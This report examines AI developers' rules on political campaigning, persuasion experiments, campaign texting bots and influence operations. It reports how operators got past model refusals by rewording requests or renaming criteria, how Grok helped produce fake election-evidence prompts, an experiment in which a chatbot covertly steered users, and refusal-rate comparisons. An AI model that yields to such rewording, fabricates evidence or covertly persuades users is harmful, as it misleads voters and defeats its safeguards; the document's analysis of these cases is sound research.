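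Google bans misleading claims only when they are made "in order to deceive". A volunteer who sincerely passes on the wrong polling date has not broken the rule, though voters would be just as misled. Google can sometimes tell an honest mistake from a lie because the prompt may state the user's purpose.

The phrase "governmental or democratic processes" clearly covers lies about how to vote. It may not cover a lie about a candidate's marriage, so Google might have to rely on its general ban on "frauds, scams, or other deceptive actions" in that case. Some voter targeting could also break Google's privacy rules, which forbid tracking people without their consent and using personal data without legally required consent.

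Bernard's article quotes the phrase from Meta's Llama policy and also notes that Meta's statement on the 2026 elections gave no information about safeguards for Llama or the Meta AI chatbot. A ban on disinformation does not restrict truthful persuasion, no matter how many voters receive it or how closely it is tailored to them.

SpaceXSI tells customers it aims "to maximize your control" over how they use its service, yet its rule on transparency is the strictest of the three if read literally. A campaign that signed its text messages without mentioning that Grok wrote them would arguably not be "transparent". Anthropic seems to allow that omission, and Google forbids only a deceptive claim that a human alone created the content. SpaceXSI's examples include phishing and fake accounts, which suggests the rule is aimed at impostors. But they also include passing off SpaceXSI's services as the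 customer's own, which a campaign chatbot with the candidate's name on it might do.

SpaceXSI also forbids forged endorsements, fabricated evidence and portraying a person "in a false light". The false-light rule could apply to an attack ad that picks out a few misleading votes. These rules cover much dishonest campaigning without using the word "election". By contrast, Perplexity, an AI search company, explicitly prohibits use for political campaigns, according to Bernard.

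### Enforcing a licence after the download

Google can enforce its terms on Gemini because every request passes through its computers. It uses automated systems and human reviewers to look for misuse, according to a help page also called *Generative AI Prohibited Use Policy*. Meta gave up that control over Llama when it published the models' weights, the numbers a model learns in training. Anyone with the weights and suitable hardware can run the model privately, without Meta seeing the prompts or answers. Users can also retrain the model to refuse less.

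Meta's acceptable use policy legally binds Llama's users because the licence incorporates it. *Acceptable Use Policies for Foundation Models* (2024) contrasts such policies with model cards, in which developers may list unsuitable uses without legally binding anyone. Llama's users also promise not to "allow others to use" the model for forbidden purposes, so a firm that builds a campaign tool on it takes on some responsibility for how its customers use that tool.

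If a user breaks the terms, Meta can withdraw permission and sue. But it first has to identify the user and show that Llama produced the text, which is hard because a paragraph about property taxes looks much the same whichever model wrote it. The downloaded model also keeps working after Meta withdraws permission, whereas OpenAI could shut off Dean.Bot by closing an account. A lawsuit would probably end long after the election, as the one over Harvey Furgatch's newspaper ad did.

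A licence that forbids only deception will have the least effect on the people most likely to deceive, because the threat of a lawsuit works best on identifiable businesses with assets and lawyers. A company selling software to campaigns would not want its rivals or customers to learn that it had broken Meta's licence, but a covert operation in another country has little reason to care about breaking it.

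Cloud companies can fill part of this gap. Many customers would rather rent a large model than buy the hardware to run it, and a company that hosts Llama for them can set its own terms, watch for abuse and close accounts. Meta can do the same for models it hosts itself. Its *Troubleshooting & FAQ* lists an API, through which customers send requests to a model, alongside its newer Muse models.

Meta could also tighten the rules for Llama models people have already downloaded. ConductAtlas, a website that annotates companies' terms, interprets the licence as letting Meta change the policy by editing the linked document, and found no stated procedure for notifying users. If Meta banned campaigning, a consultant who meant to follow the rules might break the ban without knowing, and Meta would be unlikely to find out.

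### Similar requests to several companies' models

Published comparisons mostly test requests close to campaigning, such as slogans, arguments about issues and election disinformation. In one of the simplest, *I Asked AI to Create a Pro-ICE Chant*, Olinga asked five chatbots for a chant supporting Immigration and Customs Enforcement (ICE), the American agency whose raids had set off protests. Olinga reported that Gemini, Meta AI and Grok wrote one, Grok with enthusiasm, while ChatGPT and Claude declined.

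OpenAI's current definition of campaigning would not cover a chant about ICE, which is issue advocacy that a crowd shouts in person. Claude's refusal would fit Anthropic's ban on advocating an "issue or position", which lasted until September 2025, but not the policy that replaced it. Olinga's test shows little about how often each model refuses, because the Washington Post later found that ChatGPT both accepted and refused the same request on the same day.

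A far larger study found hardly any refusals. For Sweden's 2026 election, *Issue Bias in Generative AI Writing Assistance* (2026) collected 146,350 answers to requests for help writing about political issues. Another model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, classified 0.9% of them as refusals. Models from the Chinese company DeepSeek refused most often, at 2.9%. Claude refused 0.9% of the time, Grok 0.7% and Gemini 0.6%, while OpenAI's GPT models refused only 0.2% of the time and models from the French company Mistral 0.1%.

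Gemini's low refusal rate is consistent with the audit in which it answered only 2% of election prompts. The Swedish requests were about issues, which a rule on elections would mostly not cover, and Google had also relaxed the rule in some places by then. The small differences between companies suggest that most models no longer refuse ordinary issue advocacy, whatever their developers' policies on campaigns.

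The models differed more on openly deceptive requests. Lawrence Norden of the Brennan Center described one such test to Hendrix (2026) in *How AI Is Reshaping Election Information Ahead of the 2026 US Midterms*. Norden's team asked the major chatbots how to make fake evidence of election fraud convincing, and all of them helped. The team then asked for a hundred prompts that would produce such evidence in other AI tools. Most refused, but Grok wrote the prompts, with a note that election disinformation was not a disallowed activity.

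Norden thought Grok was relying on a list of forbidden activities in its published system prompt, the standing instructions a developer gives a model. In a later run, Grok left out the remark and still wrote the prompts. SpaceXSI's current policy forbids fabricating evidence on any subject, so if a user ran those prompts in Grok, the model could help them break the contract.

ChatGPT was stricter but inconsistent. One version refused to forge a federal agency document about election fraud and offered a joke version from the "Department of Hypothetical Security" instead. The testers accepted, then had a faster version of ChatGPT change the name to the Department of Homeland Security. In October the Brennan Center repeated its spring tests on six image generators and found real safety improvements at only one company (Ahmed and Doyle, 2026, *Major AI Models Are More Willing than Ever to Create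 Fake Election Images*).

*DeflectBench* (2026) tested a less obvious kind of dishonesty by asking four models for fallacious arguments. Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5 refused most of the requests, while the other two, including Grok, almost never refused. Claude and GPT also tended to refuse the same requests, with a correlation of 0.68, where 1 is a perfect match. The researchers traced this to how the requests were framed rather than to the claims themselves, so a user might get a different answer by asking for the same argument differently.

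When Claude did write a fallacious argument, it nearly always labelled the argument as fallacious. GPT-5.5 supplied such arguments without a label or disclaimer more than forty times as often as Claude. The label would help a student learning to recognise bad reasoning, but a campaign could delete it before sending the text to voters.

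## Experiments on how far AI-written messages change political views

The developers' rules depend variously on scale, a link to a candidate or ballot measure, targeting and deception. Each rule is easier to defend if the feature it relies on makes a message more harmful. Experiments can partly test this by measuring which features change people's minds, but changing someone's mind is not necessarily harmful. *AI is a worryingly-good persuader. But don’t panic, yet* (Simon, 2026) distinguishes persuasion, which offers reasons people can inspect and reject, from manipulation, which deceives them.

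### Conversations, single messages and models

Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues ran the largest experiments, published in *Science* in 2025 as *The levers of political persuasion with conversational AI*. They recruited 76,977 paid participants in the UK. In each conversation, one of 19 models argued for one of 707 political positions. Conversations averaged about nine minutes. Participants rated their agreement from 0 to 100, and the researchers compared their final ratings with those of people who had no persuasive conversation.

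The average conversation moved opinion by 9.4 points. This is a shift in average agreement, so it does not mean that 9.4% of people changed sides. The researchers also measured how much various changes added:

| Change | Extra effect, in points |
|---|---|
| A conversation instead of one 200-word message | 2.9 to 3.6 |
| The March 2025 version of GPT-4o instead of the August 2024 version | 3.5 |
| Choosing the most persuasive of at least 12 draft replies (downloadable models) | 2.3 |
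| A prompt asking for facts and evidence instead of a basic one | 2.3 |
| Ten times as much computation in training | 1.6 |
| Information about the participant | 0.4 |

A single message moved opinion about two-thirds as much as a conversation did, by 6.1 points when GPT-4o wrote it and 6.9 points when GPT-4.5 did. A developer that banned campaign chatbots but allowed campaign letters would therefore leave much of the effect in place, at least among people who read the letters. A month after people talked to GPT-4o, 36% to 42% of the effect on their opinions remained.

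These results measure the effect on one person at a time, so they give little direct evidence about scale. Sending a letter to more people doesn't make it more convincing, but it multiplies the total effect. If a letter wins over one reader in a thousand, 200 copies will probably win no votes and 200,000 will win about 200. This supports a limit based on the number of readers, but gives less reason to limit the number of versions of a text, which OpenAI's definition of scale may also count.

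The researchers trained a second model to predict which draft reply would change a participant's mind most, and used it to choose the replies of a small Llama model. This raised the small model's effect from about 6 points to 9, which matched or beat the August 2024 version of GPT-4o. The result is a problem for any developer that relies on refusals, because a campaign turned away by a large developer could download a model and do the same.

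*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) compared AI models with human persuaders, using 18,978 text conversations with 6,923 participants. The main experiments measured participants' opinions on British policies immediately after the conversations. Compared with a group that chatted with a model about something non-political, ordinary people moved opinion by 4.7 points and 56 elite debaters moved it by 8.3. The models moved it 4.6 points more than the debaters did, although the debaters had chosen the topics, researched them in advance and could win £1,000.

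The models' advantage seems to come from how much they write. The debaters took about 95 seconds to write a 54-word reply, while the models produced 294 words almost at once. When the researchers limited a model to human speed and length, it did no better than debaters who had practised against it. This gives some support to OpenAI's preference for having a person deliver the words, since a volunteer reading a script over the phone can't supply facts as fast as a model can. It also gives more reason to restrict campaign chatbots than campaign emails, because emails can't answer a reader's objections.

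### Candidates and issues

In *Persuading voters using human–artificial intelligence dialogues*, Lin, Czarnek and colleagues (2025) ran experiments on voters' preferences in three national elections. Each participant talked to a model that argued for one of two candidates, then marked their preference on a 100-point scale running from one candidate to the other. Among 2,306 Americans in 2024, those who talked to a pro-Trump model ended up 2.9 points closer to Trump than those who talked to a pro-Harris model. In 2025, when models followed the researchers' standard instructions, the gap between the two groups was 10.0 points among 766 Canadians and 9.9 among 523 Poles.

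These gaps measure the difference between the effects of two models arguing for opposite sides, so they are not directly comparable with the British figures. If both models were equally persuasive, each moved Americans by about 1.4 points and Canadians and Poles by about 5.

The same researchers also tested a Massachusetts ballot measure to legalise psychedelic drugs. Among 193 people without extreme views, the gap in support between those who heard the case for "yes" and those who heard the case for "no" was 22.7 points. Among 99 strong opponents, talking to a model that argued for "yes" raised support by 14.8 points compared with a control conversation. The samples were small, but the effects were much larger than in the presidential race. Most Americans had probably settled their views of Trump and Harris long before, and few had thought much about psychedelics.

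Persuasiveness alone gives OpenAI good reason to include ballot measures in its limit and little reason to exclude issue advocacy. A thousand posts for a carbon tax might change more minds than a thousand for a presidential candidate. The better argument for singling out candidates and ballot measures is that a vote has consequences on a fixed date. A legislature can repeal a tax it adopted after a misleading campaign, but nobody reruns an election when voters later learn that an advertisement was wrong. Small effects also matter more in a close race. Americans who talked to the pro-Harris model were 3.1 percentage points more likely to say they would vote for Harris than those who talked to the pro-Trump model.

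It is less clear how long the American effects lasted. Lin and colleagues estimated that about a third of the original change in candidate preference remained more than a month later. But when they compared the two groups directly, the gap was about a quarter of its original size, and they could not distinguish it from zero.

The American experiment also leaves open whether naming a sponsor would weaken the effect. According to their supplement, the researchers told American participants that they would talk to an AI, described it as neutral, and revealed its instructions only afterwards. Participants could therefore discount its messages because they came from a machine, but had no reason to suspect that a campaign was behind them. Nature Asia (2025) reported instead that participants knew the AI would try to persuade them.

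### Why persuasive models make more mistakes

In the British experiments, models were most persuasive when their replies contained many facts. Asking models for facts and evidence worked better than asking for stories or appeals to the participant's moral values, and each additional checkable claim was associated with about 0.3 points more persuasion. In Lin and colleagues' experiments on candidates, telling models to avoid facts reduced the gap between the two sides from 10.0 points to 4.2 in Canada and from 9.9 to 2.2 in Poland.

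But many of the models' factual claims were wrong. Hackenburg and colleagues used a model with web search to rate the accuracy of 466,769 claims, and checked a sample of its ratings against those of professional fact-checkers. The model rated 81% of the claims as accurate. For the March 2025 version of GPT-4o, it rated 62% of claims as accurate when the prompt asked for facts, compared with 78% under other prompts.

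The researchers also estimated the effect of combining the most persuasive model, prompt and training. Such a system would move opinion by 15.9 points on average, and by 26.1 among people who started out opposed. It would make about 22 checkable claims per conversation, 30% of them inaccurate.

The errors don't seem to make the models persuasive. When the researchers told a large Llama model to invent information, it made more false claims but was no more persuasive. David Rand, who worked on both the British and the election experiments, told Science News, "It's not like lies are more compelling than truth" (*Chatbots spewing facts, and falsehoods, can sway voters*). It's more likely that a model makes errors because it runs out of good facts when pressed for more.

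A rule against falsehood therefore addresses a real harm, but probably wouldn't make models much less persuasive. A rule that depends on the user's intent doesn't cover many of the errors. A campaign could ask Gemini for the most convincing, evidence-filled case it can make and unknowingly distribute false claims without breaking Google's ban on deliberate deception. A developer could catch more of these errors by having the model check its claims before returning the text.

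### What personal data adds

OpenAI said it banned campaign applications in 2024 because it was uncertain about personalised persuasion. The best estimate so far is that personalisation helps a little. Hackenburg and colleagues tested three methods: giving models a participant's starting opinion and reasons, training models on such information along with details such as age and party, and using that information to choose between replies. On average, personalisation added 0.43 points to an effect of 8.5 points, and no method added more than one point.

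In *Testing theories of political persuasion using AI*, Argyle, Busby and colleagues (2025) ran two studies on controversial American issues. They found that tailored messages were not clearly more persuasive than a generic one, and that interactive messages had no clear advantage either. The finding on interactive messages conflicts with the British result, which is more convincing for the kind of conversation it tested because its samples were much larger.

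There is some evidence on the other side. In *The potential of generative AI for personalized persuasion at scale*, participants rated AI-written political messages as more persuasive when the messages matched their ideology, and were willing to give more money to politicians who used matching messages. A participant one standard deviation more liberal would give about $2 more out of $100 to a politician using liberal messages. This shows that people like messages that suit them, which may help with fundraising, but a participant's rating of a message is weak evidence that it changed their view.

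In Poland, Lin and colleagues also tested a version without personalisation. The gap between the candidates was 1.6 points smaller, but the estimate was so uncertain that personalisation could have widened the gap by six points or narrowed it by almost three. Personalisation seemed to make supporters of Rafał Trzaskowski, one of the two candidates, more likely to say they would vote. A personalised conversation in his favour raised their stated likelihood of voting by 4.4 points, and the gain disappeared without personalisation. Supporters of the other candidate, Karol Nawrocki, showed no comparable gain.

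This evidence weakens one argument for banning targeting, that a model with a voter's file can persuade that voter far better than a general leaflet could. To that extent, it supports Anthropic's decision to drop its ban. It doesn't address the complaints that targeting is invasive or lets a campaign tell different voters different things. The experiments also tested how to adapt a message to a person already in the conversation, not how much a campaign gains from using data to decide whom to contact, which OpenAI separately forbids.

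ChatGPT personalises political answers even when no campaign is involved. For *What does ChatGPT say about the election?* (2026), the Algorithms+Elections Project had 160 users in five states ask it the same questions just before the 2026 midterms, with its memory of past conversations both on and off. With memory on, the answers leaned slightly more towards the user's own party, by a tenth of a standard deviation (a measure of how much scores vary). The audit measured the slant of the answers and did not test whether they changed anyone's views. If they did, the more likely effect would be to strengthen users' existing opinions.

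### Getting people to act

Campaigns often want supporters to vote, donate or sign something, which may not require changing anyone's opinion. Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions*, had models ask 14,779 UK adults to sign real petitions on subjects such as nuclear disarmament. Signatures counted only if people entered their names and email addresses on a separate website. Compared with people who had a neutral conversation, participants were 12.8 percentage points more likely to sign in the first study and 19.7 points more likely in the second.

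The methods that changed opinions most did not get the most signatures, and the researchers found no significant correlation between the two effects across the conditions in each study. Supplying facts about the issue was among the best ways to change opinions, but it produced the smallest increase in signatures of eight strategies, at 16.2 points. Combining all the strategies, including emotional appeals and asking for small commitments first, increased signatures by 23.7 points. Most signatures came from people who already supported the petition, whereas opinions changed mainly among people who had not supported it.

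So a developer that tested only for changes of opinion could underestimate how useful its model would be for fundraising or turnout. A rule against false claims would also miss most of these methods, because an emotional appeal to sign a petition may not contain any. These methods are not necessarily harmful. Reminding supporters to vote is ordinary campaigning, and making the reminder more effective does not by itself make it harmful.

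### Small effects outside paid surveys

Nearly all these participants were paid, and Hackenburg and colleagues doubted that people would sit through long, dense political conversations unpaid. The best test of this is the field experiment by Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026), in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*. They recruited registered voters from California, Florida and South Dakota to use a specially built chatbot for everyday tasks, and randomly assigned 3,160 of them to three groups. For one group, the chatbot had hidden instructions to argue against the user's view of universal basic income, a regular payment to everyone, whenever the subject fitted naturally. The other two groups used an ordinary version, and one of these groups also had a single, openly persuasive conversation at the end.

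The researchers treated one question, about a payment of $1,500 a month, as a hypothetical ballot measure. Eight weeks of hidden persuasion increased support for the chatbot's side by about 1 percentage point, which they could not distinguish from zero. The single open conversation increased it by 21 points.

The comparison somewhat exaggerates the difference between open and hidden persuasion, because the researchers measured the open conversation's effect immediately, while some of the hidden effect had weeks to fade. But even among people whose conversations had given the chatbot an opportunity to bring up basic income in the last day, hidden persuasion had less than a third of the effect. The chatbot had few chances to persuade, since it raised basic income in about 3.4% of conversations, and four in ten participants in that group never saw it mentioned. When it did come up, the relevant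 sentences had a median length of 54 words in total, compared with 212 in the open conversation.

Participants easily recognised the open conversation as an attempt to persuade them, but it still persuaded them. So although Anthropic's requirement that campaign chatbots identify themselves as AI may help voters judge what they read, it won't necessarily stop them from being convinced.

This experiment concerned a company steering its own users, so it doesn't show what happens when a campaign uses a model to write text messages. Campaigns also struggle to get attention, though, since people can delete an unsolicited text without reading it all. If attention is the main obstacle, OpenAI's restrictions on distribution more directly limit a campaign's ability to overcome it than a rule about wording would, because sending more messages is one way to get more attention.

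Traditional campaigning has small effects too. Velez and colleagues compared their hidden effect, about 0.05 points on a five-point scale, to the effect of campaign advertisements on how voters see a candidate. *Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models* (2026) found that models outperformed standard campaign advertisements, and that Claude models were the most persuasive and Grok the least. Anthropic therefore has more at stake than xAI in deciding which campaigns may use its models.

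Tadepalli (2026) argues in *Where is all the AI persuasion?* that the impressive results from studies have not carried over into the real world. That fits the field experiment, but an absence of known cases is weaker evidence than a measured small effect, because a few thousand changed votes would be hard to notice.

### OpenAI stops tracking persuasion

According to Fortune (2025), OpenAI said in April 2025 that it would stop assessing models before release for the risk that they could persuade or manipulate people. Under its *Preparedness Framework* (2025), a plan for managing severe risks from new capabilities, OpenAI now tracks three areas, including biological and chemical capabilities. OpenAI said it would handle persuasion through the Model Spec, its restrictions on campaigning and lobbying, and its investigations of misuse.

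The technical reason for leaving out persuasion seems to be that the framework covers only harms that are instantaneous or irremediable, while persuasion usually works slowly and opponents can answer it. Critics replied that a company should measure a danger before it becomes serious, because after that it may be too late to prepare. A swung election is also hard to correct, though there is a fair case for leaving out harms that society can correct after they begin.

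The small effect in the field experiment supports OpenAI's view that persuasion is not yet an emergency, but the *Science* results are a better argument for testing models anyway. The March 2025 version of GPT-4o was 3.5 points more persuasive than the version from the previous August, and about 13 percentage points fewer of its claims were accurate. Outside researchers measured that change after OpenAI had released the model. Usage restrictions would not have revealed it, because monitoring can show who asks for campaign material but not how well it works.

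## Campaigns and influence operations in 2026: how limits are avoided

Researchers can pay people to talk to a chatbot, but campaigns first have to get voters to reply. Before Wisconsin's Supreme Court election in April 2026, the group Defend Our Courts texted more than 1.1 million voters it had identified as undecided. One text, published in Wisconsin Public Radio's *Thousands of Voters Chatted with AI Bot Before WI Supreme Court Election* (2026), offered "a virtual assistant" to anyone with questions about the liberal candidate, Chris Taylor. More than 10,000 people, roughly 1%, replied.

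Taylor's easy win is poor evidence that the bot helped. If the bot had persuaded one in ten of the people who replied, Taylor would have gained about 1,000 votes.

### Texting with a campaign's chatbot

Convos, the start-up that built the bot, gives an AI agent a candidate's biography, positions and past remarks, which the agent uses to answer voters. The Republican strategist Eric Wilson said in NPR's *Getting campaign text messages ahead of midterms?* (2026) that a person almost always writes and sends the first text, and the AI takes over when someone replies.

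The companies selling these services compare them to staff. Tom Carroll of Convos offers campaigns "the greatest volunteer you've ever had", who answers within 30 seconds in any language. Akillion's chief executive calls its product a "trained AI employee". Akillion also sells a service with the texting company Subtext, which advertises a "candidate persona" that needs no staff training or manual oversight. That appeals to small campaigns, but it also means nobody checks an answer before a voter reads it. Nathan Rifkin, whose company Scale to Win organises and raises funds for progressives, warned that people could lead a bot into saying "some pretty horrific things" in the candidate's voice.

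By July, Convos had signed up about 50 of the 100 campaigns it was aiming for in 2026, compared with ten the year before. A competitor, Vector Political, had sent 2.5 million texts and held 20,000 to 30,000 conversations. It also said that 5–10% of people respond. If each text had gone to a different person, at least 125,000 people would have responded, so either many people received several texts or most responses never became conversations.

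Campaigns buy AI agents partly to change minds, but the agents also record what voters care about, and Convos reports the most common questions and complaints to its clients. CBS News' *Campaign texts, now powered by AI* (2026) describes Ace Parsi, a Democrat running for Congress in West Virginia, who was "personally pretty against AI" but used the bots so that voters would feel listened to.

### Which model, and who is told

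Which developer's rules apply to a texting bot depends on the model it runs on, and Wisconsin Public Radio's report on Convos doesn't name that model. Carroll told the station that Convos differs from ChatGPT and Gemini because it relies solely on the client's data. That explains where the bot gets its facts but doesn't identify the model that writes its sentences. According to CBS News, campaign texting agents run on large language models, the same kind of technology as Claude, Gemini and ChatGPT.

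A vendor using an OpenAI model would break OpenAI's ban on public-facing campaign chatbots, but one running a downloaded Llama model would probably comply with Meta's licence if its bot didn't deceive people. Voters, reporters and rival campaigns can't tell which company's rules apply unless the vendor names its model. Carroll told Deseret News (2026) that campaigns need to deliver "personalization at scale", which combines two things OpenAI restricts.

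Campaigns in North Dakota and California must tell people in the first message if they are talking to a virtual assistant. Elsewhere, campaigns may be free to decide whether to disclose it. Andrew Missey, the co-founder of Convos, said in Campaigns & Elections' *A Startup Wants Voters to Text With an AI Agent* that the company encourages clients to disclose the AI, and that some people talk longer when they know about it. Campaigns were less willing to say publicly that they had hired such a company. Marty Santalucia of Vector Political said clients wanted to protect their "secret sauce" and were unsure how the public would react.

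Campaigns were just as inconsistent about labeling AI video ads. In the Texas Senate race, Ken Paxton's campaign put a small-print AI label on a fabricated clip of his primary opponent, John Cornyn, dancing with a Democrat. Cornyn answered with an entirely AI-generated ad that had no label.

In financial filings, 39 congressional candidates reported paying OpenAI, and two of them said they had used the subscription for advertising, according to the Washington Post analysis on Slashdot. About 30 parties and political committees also paid OpenAI. The Republican National Committee spent the most, roughly $9,700. The Dallas Express' *Chatbots, Deepfakes, and Super PACs* found that a pro-gambling group in Texas had paid Anthropic $2,614.

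Wilson told the Post that people mostly use AI to write emails, ad copy and scripts, only some of which OpenAI allows. Political consultants told the Post that the filings understate how many candidates use AI. Marketplace's *Candidates campaign for AI attention* (2026) cites a survey in which 87% of campaigns and strategists said they used AI.

Some consultants produce text mainly for chatbots to read. *US political candidates tailor messages for AI models used by voters*, a Reuters report in The Jerusalem Post, describes a pitch to the campaign of Mike Minogue, the Republican candidate for governor of Massachusetts. The consultants proposed publishing hundreds of policy pages so that chatbots would present Minogue as the best choice on key issues. Using ChatGPT to write those pages would probably break OpenAI's rule on campaign messaging, because its definition of such messaging doesn't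 require that a voter read the text. A rule against targeting individual voters would not cover the pages.

### Nine influence operations that used Claude

Most of these campaigns were willing to put their names on their messages, but the operators described in Anthropic's September 2026 report, *Detecting and countering misuse of AI*, hid theirs. The report describes nine influence operations that Anthropic disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026.

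Two of the operations were commercial. LKM Company, a French advertising agency, used Claude to write and rewrite articles for about 70 fake news sites. It published at least 8,913 articles in about 20 languages under the names of invented journalists, and promoted them through more than 250 fake commenting accounts on X. It sometimes rewrote the same story with opposite political slants for different audiences, which suggests it was working for paying clients and had no cause of its own.

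Anthropic linked the other commercial operation to BBS Bilisim Teknolojileri, an Istanbul technology company that sold a platform for manipulating elections, mainly in Malaysia. The operators used Claude to build a system that combined census data with millions of voter records to exploit tensions over race, religion and royalty in all 222 parliamentary constituencies. They also ran about a thousand fake accounts and invented allegations against an opposition politician.

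Anthropic removed four accounts that state media staff used to edit and prepare articles, captions and voiceover scripts for Russian outlets including Sputnik, RIA Novosti and RT. One user told Claude to remove its warnings that certain claims were unverified and to present those claims as confirmed. Three other accounts belonged to people working in or for Iranian propaganda institutions, who had Claude write campaign plans and manuals and invent personas.

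Anthropic found most of the operations through its own monitoring and investigations. A tip from a group that investigates the Wagner mercenary company led it to one in the Central African Republic, where a Russian-speaking operator supplied a local radio station with pro-Russian material. Some of the evidence against LKM was public. Its supposedly independent sites had published nearly identical articles about Congo and Rwanda within three minutes of each other.

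In each case Anthropic banned the accounts. It also built detectors for several of the operators' working habits and shared identifying details with other companies. It expected the operator of a fake-news network in Bangladesh to come back with new accounts.

Most of the material drew little or no response from real people. Anthropic rated eight of the nine operations on the Breakout Scale, which runs from one, for content confined to a single community on one platform, to six. A Kenyan operation scored one and LKM's network two. The Central African operation, whose content a radio station broadcast every day, scored highest, at four. Anthropic did not rate the Russian state media accounts, whose work went out through outlets that already had audiences. Distribution also mattered in the field experiment by Velez and colleagues, in which a chatbot had little effect partly because it had few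 chances to persuade. The nine operations may not be typical, because Anthropic chose the most notable cases from those it had caught.

### Five ways around a limit

The people in these cases got around limits, or could have, in five ways, each with a counterpart in election law:

| What the user changes | Counterpart in election law | Where the developer can see it |
|---|---|---|
| The telltale words | The Yellowtail ad asked viewers to call, not to vote | In one conversation, if the refused wording is there too |
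| The stated purpose | Sponsors presented attacks on candidates as lobbying | Sometimes in one conversation, more often across an account |
| The named speaker | Drug manufacturers advertised as Citizens for Better Medicare | In one conversation if the user asks for a false name, otherwise often nowhere |
| The size of each job | A sponsor could divide its spending to keep each part below a reporting threshold | Across an account, or across several linked accounts |
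| The supplier | Sponsors could move ads from television to print, which the 2002 definition left out | Nowhere, once the user has left |

Two operators got around Claude's objections by changing little more than the wording. In the Malaysian case, Claude identified one document as political defamation and refused to continue. The operator negotiated milder wording and went on building much the same thing. In the Central African case, Claude pointed out that a staff scoring system rewarded political loyalty, so the operator gave the criteria neutral names and kept the scoring. A model can notice this kind of change if the original request is still in the conversation. If the user starts a new conversation, only a system that looks across the account can connect the two requests. If someone uses the mild wording from the start, the developer has no earlier request to compare it with.

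**Purpose.** The Malaysian platform's operators described it as a defence against disinformation, but their other requests involved running a thousand fake accounts, which such a defence doesn't require. Some operators are more candid. According to OpenAI's *June 2026 Threat Report* (2026), a team that probably worked for a private Chinese company with provincial government clients uploaded a document to ChatGPT setting out its strategy for influencing public opinion. The Iranian users repeatedly told Claude which institutions they worked for. Careful operators don't volunteer such information and are less likely to appear in a developer's report.

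When someone requests an article by an invented reporter, the deception about who is speaking is visible in the prompt. It was also visible when operators linked to an Iranian opposition group had Claude imitate a real activist's Telegram account and talk to the activist's contacts. This resembled a campaign texting service, except that, as far as Anthropic knows, the contacts were unaware that an AI system was involved.

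An ordinary request can serve the same end if the user adds the false name later. In 2025 a group backed by Elon Musk ran ads in Wisconsin that, according to Swenson and Bauer (2025), were made to look like authentic support for Susan Crawford, a judicial candidate backed by Democrats. The ads called Crawford a "progressive champion" and appeared under the name Progress 2028. A request for a model to write that text would have looked like one any Crawford supporter might make.

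Candidates can also lawfully leave AI-generated ads to super PACs. Consultants told the Post they expected candidates to do this more as election day approached, as they already do with negative ads.

The Kenyan operator asked Claude for batches of exactly 50 posts, written to look like spontaneous comments from ordinary people. The Bangladeshi operator used a program that requested 15 headlines at a time and rotated through 29 accounts. It produced at least 1,500 headlines, or about 100 batches. If the batches were spread evenly, each account requested only three or four, so only a very low limit on each account's output would have stopped the operation. But the requests all had the same unusual format, and a developer that compares accounts can look for such repetition.

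A campaign can avoid one AI company's limits by switching to another company's model. Besides Dean.Bot, OpenAI suspended a chatbot imitating another 2024 presidential candidate, Robert F. Kennedy Jr. Kennedy's chatbot returned using a different company's model, according to the Social Science Research Council. A campaign may not have to switch models itself. Digiday reported that BattlegroundAI, a start-up that helps candidates write ads, used Gemini, ChatGPT and Claude together.

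Campaign staff may switch AI suppliers for reasons other than avoiding limits. Axios' *GOP campaigns go all-in on AI* (2026) reported that the Democratic National Committee barred its staff from using ChatGPT and Claude but allowed Gemini. A committee employee who asks Gemini for something OpenAI would forbid may be following office policy.

OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of our models* (2026) says that threat activity is "seldom limited to one platform". Anthropic found the Kenyan operation only because OpenAI had told it about a repeat offender on OpenAI's own services. Such tips let one developer see some of the activity that another can no longer track, but no developer can monitor a downloaded model running on a campaign's own computers.

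### Why stricter wording doesn't reach them

A developer can apply a stricter rule only to the requests it receives. Suppose a consultant asks ChatGPT for one friendly letter about Garcia's record on buses, then uses a spreadsheet to add ten thousand names and mails the letters. OpenAI sees the same request that a retired teacher might make for a letter to the editor. If OpenAI forbade all such letters, it would refuse the teacher too, and the consultant could still get the letter from another model.

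Stricter wording can help with the other patterns. For example, a developer that forbids inventing supporters gives the model a clear reason to refuse when a user asks for fake names. A general ban on campaign writing would also inconvenience users who have no good alternative. But once a user has moved to another model, tightening the first developer's policy does not limit what that user can produce. It may also drive more customers away, and the developer would then lose the kind of records Anthropic used to trace these operations.

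A rule that applies to the sender still holds when a campaign switches models. North Dakota's and California's disclosure requirements apply to a campaign's texting bot whether it runs on ChatGPT, Claude or a downloaded model, and a voter who receives an unlabelled text can report it without knowing who supplied the software. Such laws work best against campaigns with a public name and address. They would do little to deter an operator abroad who uses invented names. The Post also found that states often lack the resources to enforce their laws on deepfakes in campaigns.

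## Testing whether rules treat all viewpoints alike

Developers catch only some of the people who break their rules on political writing, so they could easily end up stopping one side more than the other. Bias can enter in three ways. A rule can target one side, as a ban on essays against gun control would. A developer can apply a neutral rule unevenly, for example by refusing Republican fundraising emails more often than Democratic ones under a ban on both. A neutral rule can burden one side more even if the developer applies it consistently. When Google and Meta stopped carrying political ads in the EU, the German Greens lost a tool they had used far more than the AfD had.

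Viewpoint consistency means treating requests the same way when they differ only in political side. A developer that achieves it has dealt with biased wording and uneven enforcement, but its rule may still burden one side more than the other.

### Rules about a subject and rules about a side

American courts distinguish restrictions based on content (what a message is about) from restrictions based on viewpoint (which side it takes). The Supreme Court explained the difference in *Reed v. Town of Gilbert* (2015). A church without a building put up signs each weekend giving the time and place of its services, and the town of Gilbert, Arizona, cited it for breaking the sign code. The code set different limits for different subjects. "Ideological" signs could measure 20 square feet and stay up indefinitely. "Political" signs could be larger on some land, but could stay up only around an election.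 Signs directing people to an event could measure six square feet and had to come down within an hour after the event.

All nine justices ruled against the town, even though it had nothing against the church and its limits applied to every religion and party. Justice Clarence Thomas wrote for the majority that the code was based on content because the limits depended on what a sign said. The town therefore had to show that the code was narrowly tailored to a compelling interest, whatever the town's motives. Thomas treated viewpoint discrimination as a worse form of the same problem. A law against using loudspeaker trucks for political speech would be based on content even if it applied to every party, and a law against using them to criticise the mayor would also discriminate by viewpoint. Justice Elena Kagan agreed that the town should lose but worried that the majority's reasoning would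 endanger many harmless sign laws.

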